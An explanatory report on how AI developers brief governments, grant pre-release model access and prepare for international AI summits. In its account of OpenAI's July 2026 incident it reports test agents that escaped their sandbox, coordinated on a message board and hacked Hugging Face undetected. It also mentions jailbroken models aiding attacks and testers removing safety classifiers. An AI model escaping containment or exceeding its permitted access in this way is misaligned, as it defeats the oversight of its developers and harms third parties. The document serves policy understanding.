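# How AI companies brief governments and prepare for AI summits

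## The government bodies, the summits and why officials depend on companies

Governments learn much of what they know about the most capable AI systems from the companies that build them. The companies meet privately with officials, let government testers try new systems early, file reports under a few laws, and bring documents and promises to international summits. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at its time, and a developer is a company that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. There are few developers, and Belfield (2024) argued in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international governance of frontier AI could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, since hardly anyone else can pay for the training.

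### Why the developer knows first

Training a frontier model means adjusting billions of numerical settings, called weights, over months of computation on text and other data. Engineers choose the data, the model's size and the training method, but they do not directly program abilities such as finding flaws in software or planning a chemical synthesis. These abilities may or may not emerge during training, and somebody has to test the model to find out. As Belfield points out, people often discover a capability only after training, and sometimes only after the model is in use. Early rules therefore relied on the amount of computation in the training run, which a developer can estimate beforehand. Belfield described 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations as the emerging standard in 2024, although the EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Nobody can tell from such a threshold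 what a model above it will be able to do.

Any answers about what a new model can do emerge first inside the company developing it. During training, the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, which its staff can test well before customers see the product. The released product may differ from all of these checkpoints. The staff also know how hard they tried to get the model to succeed at each test. A model that fails a task when given plain instructions may complete it with better tools or a hundred more attempts, so an outsider learns little from the score alone. An official without the model, the results or the people who produced them has to ask the company. According to Belfield, until recently governments learned of a new frontier model when the developer announced it, or earlier if the developer chose to tell them.

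Governments can test a model without the developer's help if its weights are public. When the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026, US government testers could examine the model on their own, and NIST, the US standards agency, lists their assessment among its publications. But testers cannot do this before the weights are released, and the leading American developers do not publish the weights of their strongest models.

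Officials can also build their own tests instead of relying on the developer's, but this is slow. In February 2025 the US government's testing centre and Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, announced a partnership. Its first product arrived twenty months later, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale assembled 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on them and found that accuracy was generally about 50 per cent, with the best model reaching 67 per cent. Models that identified a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. Scale kept the questions private because developers' models come to "overfit" to widely circulated tests, scoring well on familiar questions without having the broader skill.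 The government still needed a company to write the test, and it needs the developers' permission to run it on a model before release.

### The bodies that receive the information

Britain founded the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023, under the name AI Safety Institute, to monitor risks from advanced AI. It was the first large government team for this work. UK AISI tests frontier models and publishes research. It is not a regulator, so it can ask a developer for access but cannot insist on it or stop a release. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) explains that Britain, unlike the EU, held back from regulating the development of frontier models. The government elected in 2024 had promised to fill that gap but had not done so when the paper was written.

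Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented as a break with regulation in the name of national security. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and by late October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still appears as CAISI in most of the record.

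The centre's mandate has changed less than its name. On its page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It may sign voluntary agreements with developers, and it leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, above all in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The same office that tests developers' models is also supposed to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

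The public may not see what CAISI learns. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told a testing body attached to the Commerce Department to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The description fits CAISI, but the account is second-hand, and the centre has continued to publish at least some assessments of Chinese models.

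Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave two security agencies a role in frontier AI. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal systems and advises the operators of infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials run a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA, after consulting CISA and others, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". CISA can issue binding instructions to civilian agencies on their own defences, and is tasked with helping local utilities, rural hospitals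 and community banks obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Neither agency gains a veto over releases. Under the order, the provisions on frontier models cannot be read as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance, and the early access it describes, up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners, is voluntary. The detailed terms are hard to judge from outside because the administration finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It was also unclear over the summer how the new arrangement fits with CAISI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the order gives CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only a consultative role, and that the two tracks might connect or run side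 by side. A developer with a worrying result about hacking could reasonably take it to any of three US agencies.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position of the group. It is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can impose fines.

Legislative committees can hold hearings, take written evidence and publish recommendations, and some can compel witnesses, but they do not test models. Their conclusions depend heavily on who gives evidence and on what is known at the time. In 2018, a House of Lords committee heard evidence on AI and concluded, according to Ritchie and colleagues, that the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. The same committee proposed that Britain host a global summit on the ethics of AI by the end of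 2019. Britain hosted a summit four years after that date, with the severe risks that the committee had played down at the top of the agenda.

### The summit series

That meeting was the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to reach a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and begin international cooperation on them. Ritchie and colleagues count 27 countries in attendance and describe the resulting declaration as the first major international statement on AI safety signed by both the United States and China. South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, keeping safety on the agenda and adding innovation and inclusion. Developers promised there to publish safety frameworks, which set out their policies on severe risks.

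Later summits had a broader emphasis. France's AI Action Summit, in February 2025, covered public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on development and wide access to the technology, under the motto "People, Planet, Progress". A developer preparing evidence on biological weapons, for example, would have found the whole programme at Bletchley built around such questions, but in New Delhi it would have had to compete for attention with farming, health care and the price of computing power.

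Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027. Its government announced its plan to host in the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (June 2025), and President Guy Parmelin confirmed Geneva as the venue during the New Delhi summit. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

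The Geneva AI Summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, sets out two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The second returns safety to the title of a summit priority. Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, coordinates the preparations as the government's delegate. A series of events and consultations called "Road to Geneva" will precede the summit and is open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. The organisers have left the framework flexible enough to take in new developments.

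The main event of the Geneva AI Summit 2027 should cost about 6 million Swiss francs. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council said that sponsors may contribute, but promised that their money will not influence the agenda or the political results. The promise covers only money, so companies can still give their views in the consultations, as anyone else can.

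The summits are also getting further apart. In 2024 Belfield expected one every six to twelve months. The gap was six months between Bletchley and Seoul, nine between Seoul and Paris, and twelve between Paris and New Delhi, and it will be sixteen between New Delhi and Geneva. According to Tanner and colleagues, a United Nations scientific panel estimated in 2026 that the capacity of AI agents on software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. If that pace holds, capacity will grow between fivefold and sixteenfold from the New Delhi summit to the Geneva one. Evidence that a developer gathers for Geneva in the autumn of 2026 may describe models that are no longer at the frontier when the summit takes place in June 2027.

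### Other meetings of leaders

Leaders also discuss AI at meetings outside the series. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, meets every year. At the June 2026 meeting in Évian, France invited the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, to a working lunch with the leaders, a step Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented. In November, European Union leaders held their first AI summit in Dublin, where Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral and the scientist Geoffrey Hinton briefed them, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*.

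The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is much wider. The UN invited all 193 member states to the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and people from more than 170 countries came, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The second session will be in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit. The Dialogue has its own source of evidence, the UN scientific panel, whose 40 members declined to recommend policies for fear of politicising their findings. The panel did say that officials need evidence to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear.

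Meetings between the American and Chinese leaders are the narrowest of these and can settle things that a large summit cannot. In Lima in November 2024, for instance, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Companies have no regular seat in these talks, so the leaders learn what companies know mainly from officials who heard it earlier.

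### Four channels, one finding

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer's testers discover that a new checkpoint can break into a water utility's control software with no human help. The developer might first give the NSA and CISA a briefing (a meeting or document, usually private) in which its staff describe what they saw. The officials can ask questions, but they have to rely on the developer's account. The developer might then grant pre-release access, giving CAISI and UK AISI the model before customers get it, so that government testers can try the attack themselves and perhaps get a different result. If it plans to sell the model in Europe, it must also send the EU AI Office a report with minimum contents set by law, and an omission can lead to a fine. In June, its chief executive would make the company's summit contribution in Geneva, telling governments that AI can now threaten water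 supplies, without explaining how, and promising to test every future model for the same ability. The summit audience is the largest of the four but gets the least detail, and it hears this three months after the discovery, when the developer may already be testing a stronger checkpoint.

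## Briefings: what they contain, who gives them and how they differ from lobbying

A briefing is the fastest of the four ways to pass on a finding like the one about the water utility, and it often leaves no public record. Outsiders know about the briefings of 2026 mostly from reporters, letters that members of Congress published, and short statements by the companies.

### The definition, and where US law draws the line

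A briefing is a meeting or document in which a developer informs officials about the capabilities or risks of its models, or about its plans. The same people may also meet for other purposes, sometimes on the same day. A company that lobbies is seeking a decision, such as a vote on a bill or the choice of a regulator. In a consultation, a government that is working on a rule questions the companies the rule would affect. In a sales meeting, the company wants the agency to use its product. One way to tell these activities apart is by what officials must do afterwards for the company to get what it asked for, since a briefing requires no further action from them.

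Companies seldom inform officials purely out of public spirit. A developer that shows a senator an impressive model may hope the senator will hesitate to restrict it. The definition is based on requests rather than motives because a reporter or an auditor can sometimes find out what a company asked for, but hardly ever why it came.

American law defines lobbying differently. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (quoted in the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*), a lobbying contact is any oral or written communication to a "covered" official, on a client's behalf, about legislation, regulation or other federal policy, the running of a federal programme, or a nomination that needs the Senate's consent. Negotiating a contract counts, so selling to a senior enough official is also legally lobbying. The Act covers every member of Congress and all committee staff. In the executive branch, it covers the president,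 the vice-president, White House staff, senior appointees, people in policy-making posts, and military officers from brigadier general upward. It would not normally cover a technical specialist at the NSA.

Many communications are exempt, including testimony to a committee, comments in reply to a public notice, written answers to an official's request for specific information, and any communication that a company could not report without unlawfully disclosing protected information. An answer given orally may not be exempt, even if the same answer in writing would be. A developer could brief committee staff without requesting anything and still make a lobbying contact, if the staff were drafting an AI bill and the briefing bore on it. That briefing would be exempt if it was classified and nobody could lawfully report it.

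An employee counts as a "lobbyist" only if they make more than one such contact and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A chief executive or researcher can meet many senators and stay under that threshold, so public lobbying disclosures are a poor guide to who briefed whom.

### A briefing that also signed up users

OpenAI's sessions in April 2026 are hard to classify under the definition. The company had just released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for people who defend computer networks, to users vetted through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, OpenAI then demonstrated the model at an event in Washington for about 50 cyber defence practitioners from across the federal government, most of whom handled day-to-day security work. Agencies that wanted the model had to pass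 the same vetting as commercial customers. In the same week, OpenAI began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to get them vetted and signed up.

The demonstration meets the definition of a briefing, since officials learned about a new capability. The sign-up was sales, regardless of what the agencies paid. The event also included some advocacy. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, defended the company's tiered release, telling the audience that it would let more organisations, such as local water utilities, use advanced tools. Its rival Anthropic had just offered Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits security flaws quickly, to only about 40 organisations. Axios reported no request for a government decision. Because most of the audience were practitioners and not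 policy officials, little of this would have counted as lobbying in law.

Classifying each part of such an event separately makes more sense than labeling the whole, because the mixture affects what officials learn. People deciding whether to apply for a tool want to know what it does well. An analyst judging the threat from the same model needs to know how often it fails, what it will do once someone removes its safeguards, and how soon a hostile group could have something similar. The company has little reason to cover any of that in a product demonstration. But a defender who signs up and uses the model for a month will probably learn more about its limits than any presentation would reveal.

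### The classified sessions in April

The sessions for House staff that month were closer to pure briefings. OpenAI and Anthropic met staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified meetings on the same day, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The meetings covered the new cyber-capable models and what they meant for the security of critical infrastructure, and touched on a White House memo accusing China of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's to copy its abilities. As the companies being copied, American developers can describe the copying better than anyone, but they also gain if Washington acts against it.

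OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, and the White House. Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff on capabilities and their implications for national security. The only other details made public were the list of subjects and one aide's description of the sessions as "proactive engagement", with no test results. Separate meetings do help the staff, who can compare the two accounts.

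A different briefing in the same week had a much more visible effect. It showed members how jailbroken models, whose built-in safeguards someone has bypassed, could help a person carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger told reporters afterwards that what he saw was "very scary", and Representative Andy Ogles told them that Congress was "light years behind". The comparison is loose, since the audiences differed, but members who had watched a model respond to typed questions talked about guardrails afterwards.

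### Altman's visits in June and July

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made two trips to Washington that summer, one to lobby and one to brief. The early June trip was lobbying in the ordinary sense, because Altman came to promote proposals. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026), these included public-private collaboration on AI and a vehicle for passing some of AI's financial gains to consumers. His schedule included the White House, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senator Bernie Sanders, at a time when lawmakers were weighing a framework for AI legislation.

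The July trip began as a briefing on a coming family of models. Lehane announced on 21 July that Altman would brief the administration and lawmakers the following week, including on how the models would affect work (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models*, 2026). By the time Altman arrived, the subject had become much more awkward because OpenAI had disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Constantin's *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (2026), the model Altman was coming to discuss had solved an 80-year-old mathematical problem and carried out the hack.

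Little is public about the meetings themselves. Tolomia (2026) reported that the office of Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, confirmed a planned visit but gave no agenda. On 29 July Altman met Senators Bernie Moreno, Jon Husted and Raphael Warnock, among others, and said afterwards that they had discussed the hack "a little bit", according to The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that the main topic in the White House meetings was a preview of Astra, OpenAI's next major model family. On 1 August OpenAI told the public that an internal version of Astra had produced advances on ten open problems in mathematics.

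The preview was a briefing, but OpenAI also had other business with the government. Altman talked with the White House about building tools that would let the government "pace" AI development if it ever chose to. According to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the White House visit also covered the details of the government's planned voluntary tests. This was consultation, since the administration was still working out the tests. A few days later, OpenAI said in a separate statement that it had asked the administration to put the Commerce Department's AI safety specialists at the centre of any cybersecurity testing. This was an important request for a decision, because Executive Order 14409 had given the leading role to the NSA.

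Lehane's remarks before the trip also mixed information with advocacy. He described the new models' capabilities, then called for a national standard and a process for getting leading models to cybersecurity specialists. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was in Washington that week to lobby (Claims Journal's word) for a proposed regulator. An official with many meetings that July would have heard facts about new models and preferences about who should oversee them from the same few people.

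Governments sometimes brief companies, too. The White House invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to a meeting on 4 August about the voluntary tests, whose details it had just finalised.

### When Congress asks

The companies chose the subject and timing of the April and July briefings. On 31 July Ogles, who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, requested one themselves, in a letter asking Altman to brief them on the Hugging Face break-in (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were troubled that the models had overcome the controls around them and that OpenAI "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and begun investigating before OpenAI made contact. The two members also raised the concern that safeguards against misuse can stop defenders from using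 a model to investigate an attack. They announced the request on 3 August in House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). The letter was a request rather than a subpoena and set no date for the briefing.

Representative Greg Casar tried written questions instead, which produced a better record of what OpenAI would and would not disclose. He wrote on 10 August and OpenAI replied on 31 August. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. He wrote that OpenAI had not said how often its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet, how it had classified the models involved under its own safety framework, or whether it had shared information about the incident with law enforcement or any government agency. "Your response names none," Casar wrote of the agencies. Altman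 had told reporters in July that "we've been engaged in a lot of meetings about what's happening there". Both statements can be true, since Altman did not say who the meetings were with, but an outsider cannot tell from them which agency knew what.

The public account was also changing quickly. On 30 July The American Bazaar was still describing one experimental agent that had attacked two companies. In late August METR, an independent evaluator, found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an improvised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Casar noted that agents had first breached OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May, and that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July. A senator who relied on the public account at the end of July would have badly underestimated the scale of the attack. Altman may have said more in private,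 or OpenAI may not have known the full scale yet.

A public hearing puts the company in a weaker position than a briefing, because the committee picks the questions and the answers go on the record. Josh Hawley, the chairman of a Senate subcommittee, invited Altman to testify on 30 September about attacks by AI agents. Altman declined, according to Hawley's account in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The day before, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI over the same incident, which would give any company's lawyers a reason to keep its chief executive from speaking publicly. Congress was still pursuing the subject at the end of the year. Around a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI firms and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that federal agencies were not enforcing existing laws,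 according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026).

### What the companies spend on lobbying

Lobbying leaves better records than briefing because companies must report their lobbying spending every quarter. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, its highest quarterly total up to then, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Larger technology companies spent more, with Microsoft at $2.69 million, Google at $3.57 million and Meta at $5.99 million. Anthropic spent over $3.5 million in the first half of the year, more than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025. Its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury to discuss topics including export controls, cybersecurity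 and AI safety standards. The company had an urgent reason to lobby, because export controls the Commerce Department imposed on it in June had led it to switch off two of its models for a time.

Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million. That was 23 per cent more than in the second quarter and 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the government watchdog group POGO. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Nvidia accounts for a large share, though it does not compete with the other two at the frontier. The growth rate implies a combined second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, and subtracting Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending leaves about $2.9 million for Nvidia. Meta again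 spent the most of any big technology firm, at $5.9 million, according to Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

According to Fortune (2026), Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet and Meta accounted for 174 of them.

These sums do not measure spending on briefings. They include work on copyright, child safety, health care and energy. Under the Act, research and preparation count as lobbying activities only if the company intended them for use in lobbying contacts when it did the work. The total therefore excludes a hacking test that a developer runs for its own safety decisions, even if a lobbyist later quotes the result.

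### Who prepares a briefing

Policy staff arrange the meetings and usually do the talking. At OpenAI, Lehane, a veteran of Democratic politics and Airbnb, oversees relations with governments. Sasha Baker, previously the Pentagon's acting policy chief, leads national security policy and spoke at the April event about sharing threat intelligence with agencies. Anthropic gave the equivalent job to Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council. Former officials know which office can act on a finding and how to write for it, and they can easily reach their old colleagues.

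The evidence comes from other staff. Each large developer has researchers who test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking. The Preparedness team does this work at OpenAI, and the Frontier Red Team does it at Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic's testers were part of its policy organisation, whereas such teams more often belong to research or safety departments. This arrangement can get results to government officials more directly, but it also means that the people who produce the evidence work for the executives who deal with the government, which raises the question of whether the evidence is independent.

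Lawyers worry that a document handed to an official may reveal trade secrets or surface in a lawsuit. After the Hugging Face disclosure, 15 Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents, which could well include briefing notes. Presumably, lawyers review any written briefing on a serious incident and prefer careful, general wording to detail that later findings may contradict.

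Classified sessions add another obstacle, because attendees need a security clearance. Employees can get a US clearance only if a government body sponsors them, and with rare exceptions only citizens qualify. Many AI researchers are not US citizens, so the person who ran the decisive test may be unable to attend, and a cleared colleague then has to explain it second-hand. The developer's own result is not normally classified, because the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. Officials may want a classified setting mainly so they can discuss the government's own intelligence and the weaknesses of particular systems.

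The head of policy and the senior lawyers probably approve the text of a briefing, with the chief executive involved when the audience is a minister or the White House. This is an inference from who speaks at such meetings and who would bear the consequences of a mistake, because the published rules cover only a related decision. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company rates a model and decides whether its safeguards suffice, but it does not cover what Altman says to a senator. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

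### Engineers at the NSA, and the Frontier Model Forum

Some company staff stay at the agency instead of just visiting. Anthropic has placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to help it use Mythos, according to one anonymous source who spoke to the Financial Times and is cited in CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA*. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, covered the same story, so the article is not independent confirmation. Its headline mentions offensive operations, but the source did not say whether the engineers take part in operations or only help with the software.

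The placement is surprising because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which in March labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to support the use of its models in autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, told CPO Magazine that cleared contractors have always worked alongside operators in such programmes, and that only the tool is new.

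Placing engineers at an agency is a service to a user, so under the definition it is closer to sales than to briefing, but it probably conveys more than most briefings do. An engineer who sits with analysts for weeks will hear which tasks the model fails at and explain why, and the analysts can ask questions as they come up. The company also learns what the agency wants from a model. Since June the NSA's director has also been responsible for deciding which models count as covered frontier models, so the agency may be learning about one of the strongest candidates partly from the staff of the company that makes it.

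Developers also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes papers on common methods for testing and managing severe risks. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A finding can therefore reach rival companies before it reaches a government, which helps if their models have the same weakness. The Forum's papers present the view its members could agree on and leave out the single-model results that a company would give in its own briefing. When an association like the Forum employs lobbyists, the Lobbying Disclosure Act treats the association as the client, not its individual members.

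### From a test result to an official's desk

OpenAI's Astra is the best-documented recent example of how a model goes from a company's testers to government review, though the record has gaps. By early September OpenAI had rated it "critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level. The company's rules require stronger safeguards for such models during development and before release. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that Altman confirmed the administration had reviewed the model and said of the voluntary process, "But we of course did it".

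| Step | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Testers measure how well Astra can hack | A rating presupposes tests | Inferred |
| OpenAI rates the model "critical" | Axios, 3 September | Documented, without the date or the names of those who decided |
| Policy staff and lawyers turn the result into a text for officials | Who speaks at such meetings, and the legal risks | Inferred |
| OpenAI announces that Altman will brief officials | Lehane's remarks of 21 July | Documented |
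| Altman previews Astra at the White House | Axios, 2 August | Documented |
| The preview includes the hacking results | The timing, and the concern over the break-in | Inferred |
| The administration reviews the model | Altman's confirmation | Documented |
| A reviewer writes up the findings for the official who decides | Ordinary practice in government | Inferred |

The inferred steps are mostly those where a finding is passed on or rewritten, which is where it is easiest to soften or misunderstand. A tester may write that the model succeeded in three attempts out of ten, with heavy assistance, on a simplified network. A policy adviser with only one page may reduce that to "can attack networks" or "shows early signs of cyber capability", and officials would respond very differently to the two phrases. Casar's questions concerned these steps. Casar had asked at what level OpenAI had classified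 the models in the Hugging Face incident, on what date and by whom, and had no answer by 2 September.

The clearer evidence for the last step, a decision, concerns an earlier model. In June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, called it the first such request to an American company before a launch. Altman later said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration, but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). Officials evidently learned something about GPT-5.6 that worried them enough to act, but the public record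 does not show whether they learned it from a briefing or from testing the model themselves.

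## Government access to models before release

Pre-release access lets a government body use and test a model before customers can. It matters whether officials tested GPT-5.6 or only heard about it, because testers can find out that a company is wrong about its own model. They can try the model on a network the company has never seen and get a different result from the one in a briefing. They still depend on the company to provide the model, and the company usually decides which version they get and how long they can use it.

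Access also gives a government much less power than licensing. A licensing authority, such as a medicines regulator, can refuse permission to sell a product, but neither CAISI nor UK AISI can forbid a release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cites a New York Times report that some Trump administration officials in the spring of 2026 wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them. Executive Order 14409, signed a month later, takes this approach.

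Officials may have more influence in practice than they do formally. The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June, and only selected US organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 after a government review, as Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the emerging system a "de facto licensing regime" (quoted in Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). That label would fit if companies suffered for refusing such requests, but the known cases do not show whether they do.

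### What testers may receive

In the simplest form of access, testers use the model as a customer would, with all its safeguards in place. They learn what the public will be able to do with it and how easily someone can get around its refusals. If the model produces no working attack, it is hard to tell whether it lacks the skill or is refusing to use it.

To measure a model's capabilities separately from its safeguards, testers need a version with the safeguards removed. Developers usually protect a released model with classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests or answers. UK AISI can have these switched off because it is a trusted testing partner, according to its *Incident Report* of August 2026. It then measures what the model can do without the filters, which is roughly what a person could get by stealing the weights or reliably bypassing the filters. Testers can also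 estimate how much protection the filters provide by running the same tasks with and without them. The unfiltered result alone would exaggerate the risk from ordinary customers.

Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, including configurations it did not sell, along with internal security information. Ticong adds that the testers had data from the classifiers they were trying to defeat, and that Anthropic changed its defences as a result. Testers can look for gaps much faster when they see how a classifier scored a request than when they see only a refusal.

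Internal test results can reveal events too rare for an outside test to catch. A government team with a few hundred runs would almost certainly miss a behaviour that occurs once in a million runs. After several of its models reached real computer systems during outside testing, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar severity. But officials who rely on such a search have to trust the developer's logs, its definition of severity and, in this case, its own model as the reviewer.

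Staff time is a less obvious form of access, but it can prevent testing errors. The people who trained a model know which tools it works well with and can often tell whether a strange failure comes from the model or from the test. For the same incidents, Anthropic gave METR, the independent evaluator, both transcripts and access to its staff. Government testers with the same help could ask what happened and why the company thinks it happened, but they would also hear the company's preferred explanation before forming their own.

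### The agreements with CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, reached the first American agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 CAISI signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the agreements allow the government to evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. The Commerce Department also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. The five companies with agreements did not include Meta, which also trains large models.

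The centre's director, Chris Fall, had just taken over from Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee whom the administration had reportedly pushed out after four days. Reports had also appeared the day before the announcement that the White House was considering formal vetting of new models, which would be stricter than the voluntary agreements the companies were signing.

These agreements still matter after the executive order because CAISI's remit covers biology and chemical weapons as well as hacking, while the order's tests cover only cyber capability. A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but poor at breaking into networks would fall below the order's threshold, and the government would depend on the CAISI agreements for early access to it.

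### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, after withdrawing an earlier version over fears for American competitiveness. Agencies had 60 days to build the system for frontier models, which put the deadline at 1 August, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The text in the Federal Register lays down this procedure:

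1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop the classified cyber tests. They consult White House offices and NIST, and may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
2. The director of the NSA determines the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon.
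3. A developer can approach the government while a model is still under development to find out whether it meets the threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The terms must deal with confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, permitted use and nondisclosure.
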